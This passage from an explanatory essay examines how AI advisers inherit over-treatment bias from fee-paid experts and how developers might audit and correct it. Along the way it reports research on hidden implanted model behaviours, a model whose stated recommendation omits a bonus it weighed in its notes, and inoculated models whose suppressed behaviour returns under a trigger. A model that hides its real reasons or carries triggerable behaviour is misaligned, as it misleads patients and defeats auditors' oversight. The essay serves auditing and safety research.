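The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings changed by only about half a point to one point, so an acknowledgement is poor evidence that a preference influenced the advice. The differences in the first column matter more for detecting inherited bias because they existed before the patient expressed any preference.

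These results are very tentative. The main experiment consisted of 104 answers, one for each combination of model, case and preference, so each default is an average of two. No clinician checked the ratings or established how aggressive the treatment should have been. A small shift may be correct if only one treatment is safe.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model whether money influenced its training would take much less work. Some experiments suggest that models can describe their learned tendencies. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional people with random preferences, such as how much one of them cared about ceiling height in a flat. The training data never stated these preferences. When the models were asked how much weight they gave each feature, their answers correlated at about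 0.5 with the weights their choices revealed. Practice at reporting other preferences raised this to about 0.75.

Broader questions produce much worse answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about AI agents in general worked just as well. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

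Additional training can make models more likely to reveal hidden behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on using models with known implanted behaviours. One of their examples is a deceptive car mechanic who plays down safety problems. With this add-on, an automated auditor identified the hidden behaviour of 56 other models in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best method. But in two further tests, the share of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10% when the behaviour was already present in the model on which the researchers trained the add-on. A bias that a chatbot absorbed in its original training might be similarly hard to reveal. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the add-on can also cause models to describe behaviours they don't have.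 Their own version roughly halves the rate of such errors.

A model might describe its own rule for recommending treatment accurately without mentioning money. A model trained to copy dentists who sincerely believe in early fillings learns to recommend them and to explain that decay spreads. If the dentists' records never mentioned their fees, the model has no financial motive to report, even though the rule could exist only because fees influenced the dentists.

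A model's explanation can also leave out considerations that appeared in its reasoning. So and Imas present one case in which the model calculates in its working notes that a cut would secure the chief executive's bonus, then writes that the bonus should not drive the decision. Its recommendation to the chief executive gives other reasons for the cut and does not mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that this example alone does not establish why the two texts differ.

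Asking a model about its rules is more useful than asking about its motives, because an auditor can check the answers. If the stated rule is to fill any lesion visible on an x-ray, the auditor can test the model on 50 x-rays of shallow lesions and count how often it recommends a filling.

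## Correcting inherited bias: data, training targets and the incentives of those who deploy

Suppose an audit finds that a model over-treats 31% of clients with minor problems, and that the experts' pay accounts for 16 of those 31 percentage points. The developer's remedies depend on how much she knows. Some require only the name of the expert behind each record, while others require knowing how that expert earned her money, when her fees changed, or what the right advice would have been.

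### Choosing whose records to trust

A developer who knows only which expert made each record can try to estimate how reliable each expert is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present an algorithm that learns what to do and whom to trust at the same time. It assumes that each demonstrator follows an ideal policy some of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two options, a demonstrator of reliability ρ chooses the intensive treatment with probability

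ρ × *q* + (1 − ρ) × 0.5,

where *q* is the ideal policy's probability of choosing it. The algorithm looks for the values of *q* and ρ that make the records most likely.

This works well when poor demonstrators act at random. In one simulated game where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, the algorithm scored 0.91 on average, compared with 0.18 for ordinary cloning. It also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by strength without access to their ratings.

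In the running example, fee-paid experts over-treat 35% of minor cases and salaried experts 15%. The algorithm would rate the salaried experts as more reliable, because 15% is further from 50%, and it would set *q* at 15% or lower. But suppose 60% of fee-paid dentists and 40% of salaried ones fill a borderline lesion that needs no filling. No value of *q* fits both groups, because random choices can pull a dentist towards 50% but never past it. If the algorithm scores dentists separately for this kind of lesion, the best fit favours the group with more records. Fee-paid dentists supplied 80% of the records, so the algorithm would label filling as correct and model the salaried dentists as guessing. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor performance is simple and suggest extending it beyond random noise.

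A developer who knows how the experts were paid can favour the salaried ones directly. Using only their records would reduce over-treatment from 31% to 15%, but she would lose 80% of her data, and with it much of what the model could learn about rare conditions. Counting each salaried record four times would keep all the data and give the two groups equal weight, reducing over-treatment to 25%.

Neither approach works fully if salaried experts have picked up habits from colleagues with a financial stake, as happened among American doctors who took no drug company money but whose colleagues did. Suppose the salaried dentists trained under practice owners and would over-treat only 10% of minor cases if those owners had never earned fees. Their records still show 15%, and no weighting of the two groups can produce an average below that. The extra 5 points result from the fees, but they don't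 count as inherited bias as defined here because the salaried dentists have no financial stake.

### Labelling records with the expert's pay

The developer can also keep every record and add a line to each stating how the expert was paid. The model then learns to over-treat 35% of minor cases when the label is "fee per service" and 15% when it is "salary". Once the model is in use, the developer always supplies the "salary" label. The model can still learn to read x-rays from everyone's records, but it will also still over-treat 15% of minor cases.

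This requires salaried records for every kind of case. If only fee-paid dentists place implants, the model has to extrapolate what a salaried dentist would say about them. Labeling errors also distort the salaried rate, mostly when fee-paid records are labeled as salaried. If a tenth of the fee-paid records are mislabeled this way, the rate under the salary label rises from 15% to about 21%, whereas mislabeling a tenth of the salaried records as fee-paid leaves it at 15%.

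A related method is *inoculation prompting*. Instead of describing the expert's pay in the training examples, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when the model goes into use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change how the model behaves in general.

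One of their experiments closely resembles labelling by pay. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the trained model never answered in Spanish without that instruction. Similarly, a developer could add an instruction to recommend unneeded fillings to the fee-paid records and leave the salaried ones unchanged. If this worked perfectly, the model would learn its default from the salaried records and over-treat 15% of minor cases.

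Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a misleading pattern in training data, which is closer to the problem of fees. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews using data in which all the favourable reviews and none of the others mentioned ambiance, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the pattern. Naming an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

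The developer therefore has to know what the bias is, and small changes in the wording of the instruction can matter. In an experiment on models that flatter users, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They recommend testing instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour, but this test is not always reliable.

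Adding the instruction to sound records seems to do little harm, which is useful because the developer can't tell which of the fee-paid dentists' fillings were unnecessary. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, set aside a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data, and inoculated the rest. They repeated the clean examples until these filled a quarter of the training run, and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the bad behaviour. In all six of their tests, which included harmful medical and financial advice, the bad behaviour appeared less often under ordinary prompts than with standard inoculation. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones made it noticeably more common, while the opposite mistake mattered little, much as with the pay labels. The first mistake is a risk with expert advice, because even the salaried dentists' records contain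 unnecessary treatment.

An inoculated model can also look better than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to identify as Hitler when asked to answer in a particular format. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of answers. With inoculation, the rate was at or near zero for most of the trained models, but it rose to almost 100% when the researchers put the training instruction back. Even telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character often brought the behaviour back. A dental model might pass a general test and then recommend unnecessary treatment when a clinic's software adds a reference to fees to the prompt, even an instruction to ignore them.

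An auditor can search for such triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is most likely to revive a suppressed behaviour when it produces internal activity in the model similar to that produced by the training instruction. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor.

Model size may matter too. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that inoculation effectively prevented the spread of bad behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters but worked less well in one with 7 billion. All these experiments used conspicuous behaviours, such as a change of language or dangerous advice, so they are weak evidence about subtler ones, such as a tendency to recommend slightly too many fillings.

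### Using fee changes to isolate the effect of pay

Weights and labels rely on comparing fee-paid experts with salaried ones, who may differ in ways other than pay. In the earlier example, dentists who believed in early drilling tended to open their own practices, so pay accounted for only 13 of the 20 percentage points between the two groups.

Economists deal with this problem by finding an *instrument*, which here means something that changes the fee gap but has no connection with what dentists believe. Suppose a government redraws its fee districts, which raises the fee gap by half a unit for some fee-paid dentists and leaves it unchanged for others. If over-treatment rises by 6.5 points more among the affected dentists, the effect of the fee is

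6.5 / 0.5 = 13 points per unit of fee gap.

The developer can fit a model of the dentists' decisions that includes this effect, then set the fee gap to zero when the model gives advice. The fee-paid dentists' over-treatment rate falls from 35% to 22%, and a model trained on the usual mixture of records recommends over-treatment in about 21% of minor cases. Using the salary label would lower that to 15%, because it also removes the difference in belief between the two groups. A developer who wants to reduce over-treatment may therefore prefer the label, but measuring how much of it pay caused requires the instrument.

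The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- *The fee change has no connection with other reasons for treating.* This fails if the government raised fees where dentists were already finding more decay.
- *It changes the fee gap.* Adding the same amount to the price of every service would not.
- *It affects decisions only through the fee gap.* This fails if a new guideline came into force at the same time, or if patients' own costs changed too.
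- *The effect of the fee simply adds to the other influences on the decision.* Without an assumption of this kind, the data can give only upper and lower limits.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses instruments to solve a different problem in cloning. When a pilot flies a drone in a steady wind, the wind affects both the drone's position and its recorded course, so a clone may learn to swerve. The paper's algorithms use the drone's earlier position as the instrument, because the current wind had not yet affected it. The algorithms compared favourably with ordinary cloning in simulated control tasks. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) adds a test for whether a proposed instrument is valid.

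A developer could make matters worse by applying such an algorithm to dental records without adapting it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden influences that the expert knows about from those she does not. In the paper's example, airline staff who set profit margins know about seasonal demand but not about fluctuating operating costs, and the data record neither. The algorithm removes the influence of the costs, but it tries to infer the season from past records so that it can imitate the staff more closely. A dentist knows her own fees, so the algorithm would treat them like the season and preserve their influence. These three papers provide much of the mathematics for the dental version, but none uses fee changes as instruments or offers evidence that the dental version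 works.

### Training on something other than the expert's decision

The methods described so far still copy somebody's decisions, so they keep whatever errors that person would make even without a fee. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) uses the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A developer can train a language model to predict the treatment plans in doctors' notes, but this imitation takes no account of patients' later heart problems, their side effects or how they felt about either, and choosing the right treatment depends on all of these.

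One alternative is to train on outcomes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language model proposes treatments, and a separate model trained on hospital survival selects one. The reward is +100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and zero at every earlier step. The researchers did not have to decide how to weigh one bodily measurement against another, but they note that this signal is sparse and arrives late. The system also writes a rationale for each choice, which it learned to do from clinicians' recorded actions. It writes the rationale after making the choice, so the rationale is not evidence of why it chose the treatment.

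Survival is a poor measure of whether a filling was good advice, and even the health of the tooth would be misleading by itself. In the leaking car example, a new cooler always stops the leak, so a model that earned 10 for every working car would have no incentive to fit a gasket. If the developer subtracts the cost of the repair, the model earns 8 for fitting a gasket when the problem is minor and only 4 for fitting a cooler, which gives it an incentive to diagnose correctly. The developer also needs to know what happened to similar clients who went without the treatment. If the experts treated the sicker clients, a simple comparison of outcomes would mislead her.

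Another option is to train on an agreed standard. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for following the American College of Radiology's criteria for when a scan is appropriate. The paper cites estimates that 20–50% of CT scans in the United States are unnecessary. *MedGuideX* (2026) turns guideline recommendations into small computer programs that take a full description of a patient and return the guideline's advice, and it rewards a model for giving the same answer. Some questions also require the model to work out a missing fact and predict how the advice would change.

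A standard of this kind does not shift whenever doctors' fees change, though the people who write it may have their own financial interests. The college bases its criteria on evidence, but it represents radiologists, many of whom earn money from scans.

Some standards that look independent are records of past decisions. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, tried to stop language models from recommending too many drugs. In the records they used, from a Boston hospital's critical care units, doctors had prescribed an average of 22.93 drugs per patient. GPT-4 recommended 85.83 for the same kind of patient, and LLaMA-3 recommended 150.94, nearly every drug on the list. The researchers then trained an older LLaMA model to answer yes or no for each drug, using the doctors' prescriptions as the correct answers. It recommended 23.66 drugs on average and matched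 the prescriptions much more closely than GPT-4 did.

This was a large improvement, because the untrained models' excess was far greater than any plausible excess in the doctors' prescribing. But the method defines over-prescription as recommending more than the doctors did, so it would reproduce any bias in their prescriptions. If 3 of a patient's 23 prescribed drugs were useless, a model that recommended exactly the other 20 would score 0.93 on the study's main accuracy measure, while one that copied all 23 would score a perfect 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real prescriptions may contain errors and biases, and leave correcting them to future work. The study contains no evidence that fees had inflated these prescriptions.

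If no good standard exists, the developer can pay for second opinions from experts who will not provide the treatment. She could send them the original x-rays without the first dentist's diagnosis or decision, so that neither influences them. Second opinions are expensive, but she does not need one for every record. If the reviewers are right, 500 randomly chosen shallow lesions are enough to estimate a 15% rate of unnecessary fillings to within about 3 percentage points. She can then test the model on the reviewed cases, or use them as the small set of clean examples with which inoculation works best.

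The same reviewers can also compare a chatbot's answers for preference learning. They should not have spent their careers in practices that depend on the treatment. Who pays for the review also matters, because an insurer's reviewer earns nothing from a filling, but her employer saves money when she rejects one.

### Correcting too much

If a model over-treats, its developer could penalise every recommendation of the intensive treatment, but this would also discourage the treatment for clients who need it. Suppose the model recommends the intensive treatment to 31% of 50 clients with a minor problem and 95% of 50 clients with a major one. The table shows the effect of subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds of recommending the intensive treatment. The last column uses the values from the leaking car example, where each over-treatment wastes 4 and each under-treatment loses 6.

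| Penalty on the log-odds | Minor problems over-treated | Major problems under-treated | Value lost per 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 5% | 77 |
| 1.5 | 9% | 19% | 75 |
| 2.5 | 4% | 39% | 124 |

The medium penalty removes most of the over-treatment but hardly reduces the total loss, and the large one makes clients much worse off. If the developer measured only over-treatment, she would choose the large penalty.

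Adding records from experts paid by capitation causes a similar problem. Suppose fee-paid experts over-treat 35% of minor problems and under-treat 2% of major ones, while experts paid by capitation over-treat 5% and under-treat 20%. A model trained on equal numbers of both would over-treat 20% of minor problems and under-treat 11% of major ones. The biases do not cancel out, because they harm different clients. A uniform penalty would also be wrong for heart tests, where the outcome test showed that doctors were missing high-risk patients as well as testing too many low-risk ones. To correct both mistakes, the developer has to teach the model to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

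### When the buyer prefers the biased model

A developer who removes the bias may find that her customers preferred the old model. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 clients with minor problems a year and earns 100 more per client from the intensive treatment than from the modest one. If clients follow the model's advice, a model that over-treats 31% of them earns the clinic 16,000 a year more than one that over-treats 15%. An owner who intends no harm will still choose the biased model if he tries both for a month and keeps the one that brings in more revenue per visit.

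Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, described this incentive in an interview with Shryock (2026), *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*. Fees generally reflect the time and effort a clinician is expected to spend, but a provider can repeat an AI service at little cost and bill for it each time. Pearson said many health systems paid by fees are finding ways to raise revenue with technology. Accountable care organisations, which take on some financial risk for the cost of their patients' care, have adopted it more slowly because they have not seen convincing evidence that it improves results and lowers total costs.

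Payment reform could change which AI model a clinic wants. Medicare's new Access Model pays technology companies directly for managing chronic illness if their patients reach set clinical goals. A company paid this way has less reason to add services that don't help, though it may prefer patients who are likely to improve anyway. A clinic paid a fixed amount per patient would have reason to choose a model that recommends too little treatment. Reform also doesn't change models that are already trained, so a clinic that moves its dentists to salaries but keeps its old software would still get advice that reflects the old fees.

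The buyer may also be able to change a sound model's advice with an instruction. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) describes a case, presented by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, of a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended hormone treatment when asked to answer as a specialist in children's hormones, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when asked to answer as an insurance representative. If a developer has labelled training data by how the experts were paid, a clinic could likewise ask the model for "fee per service" advice. Dymkiewicz and colleagues made unwanted behaviour harder to request by training the model to tie it to a password that the developer could then block.

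Developers could at least publish a label describing how a model behaves by default. It might show how often the model recommends intensive treatment in a standard set of cases, how much that changes when the instructions mention fees, and how its choices compare with those of patients, salaried doctors and insurers. A clinic's own instructions can change the results, so someone would have to repeat the tests on the version patients use. The test cases would also need replacing regularly, because developers may end up training later models on them.

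Such a label would help a hospital or regulator choose between models, but it would help an individual client much less. Based on the figures in the first row of the table, about a quarter of the model's intensive recommendations are unnecessary. A client who reads this still doesn't know whether the recommendation he received is one of them.

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. The estimators did not discount the suggestions enough to compensate, so they did worse than without disclosure, while the advisers earned more.

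One explanation is that advisers feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning. This does not obviously apply to software, but it could apply to the people who write a clinic's instructions or present the model's advice. Clients might also discount a model's advice too little, whoever wrote the warning. A disclosure rule with gaps can redirect the bias, as when Indian insurance agents switched to products whose commissions they did not have to reveal.

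Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that chatbots designed to act like trusted advisers should meet a stronger obligation, a *fiduciary duty*. This is the legal duty to act in a client's best interests, which doctors, lawyers and investment advisers often have. Erickson argues that the companies behind the chatbots could bear the legal responsibility. A company would have to disclose a conflict of interest, remove it, or have the chatbot decline to advise. For example, a chatbot whose owner took money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans.

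Answering objections to the fiduciary duty, Erickson argues that a chatbot is more than a tool because ordinary tools do not present themselves as advisers, and that the duty is practical because other professions work under such duties. Erickson also argues that the duty would not make chatbots overrule their users, since a fiduciary can warn a user about a risk without refusing to help.

Many of the doctors who over-treat already have a duty of loyalty, but it is difficult to enforce because a patient can rarely show that any one treatment was unnecessary. The duty also allows for honest mistakes, so a company with no conflict of interest may sell a model that learned from conflicted experts without breaching it. A duty of loyalty would therefore miss much inherited bias unless it came with a duty to test for that bias. These duties should be easier to enforce against a company than against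 a dentist, because an auditor can give the company's model a thousand cases of shallow lesions and count how often it recommends a filling.
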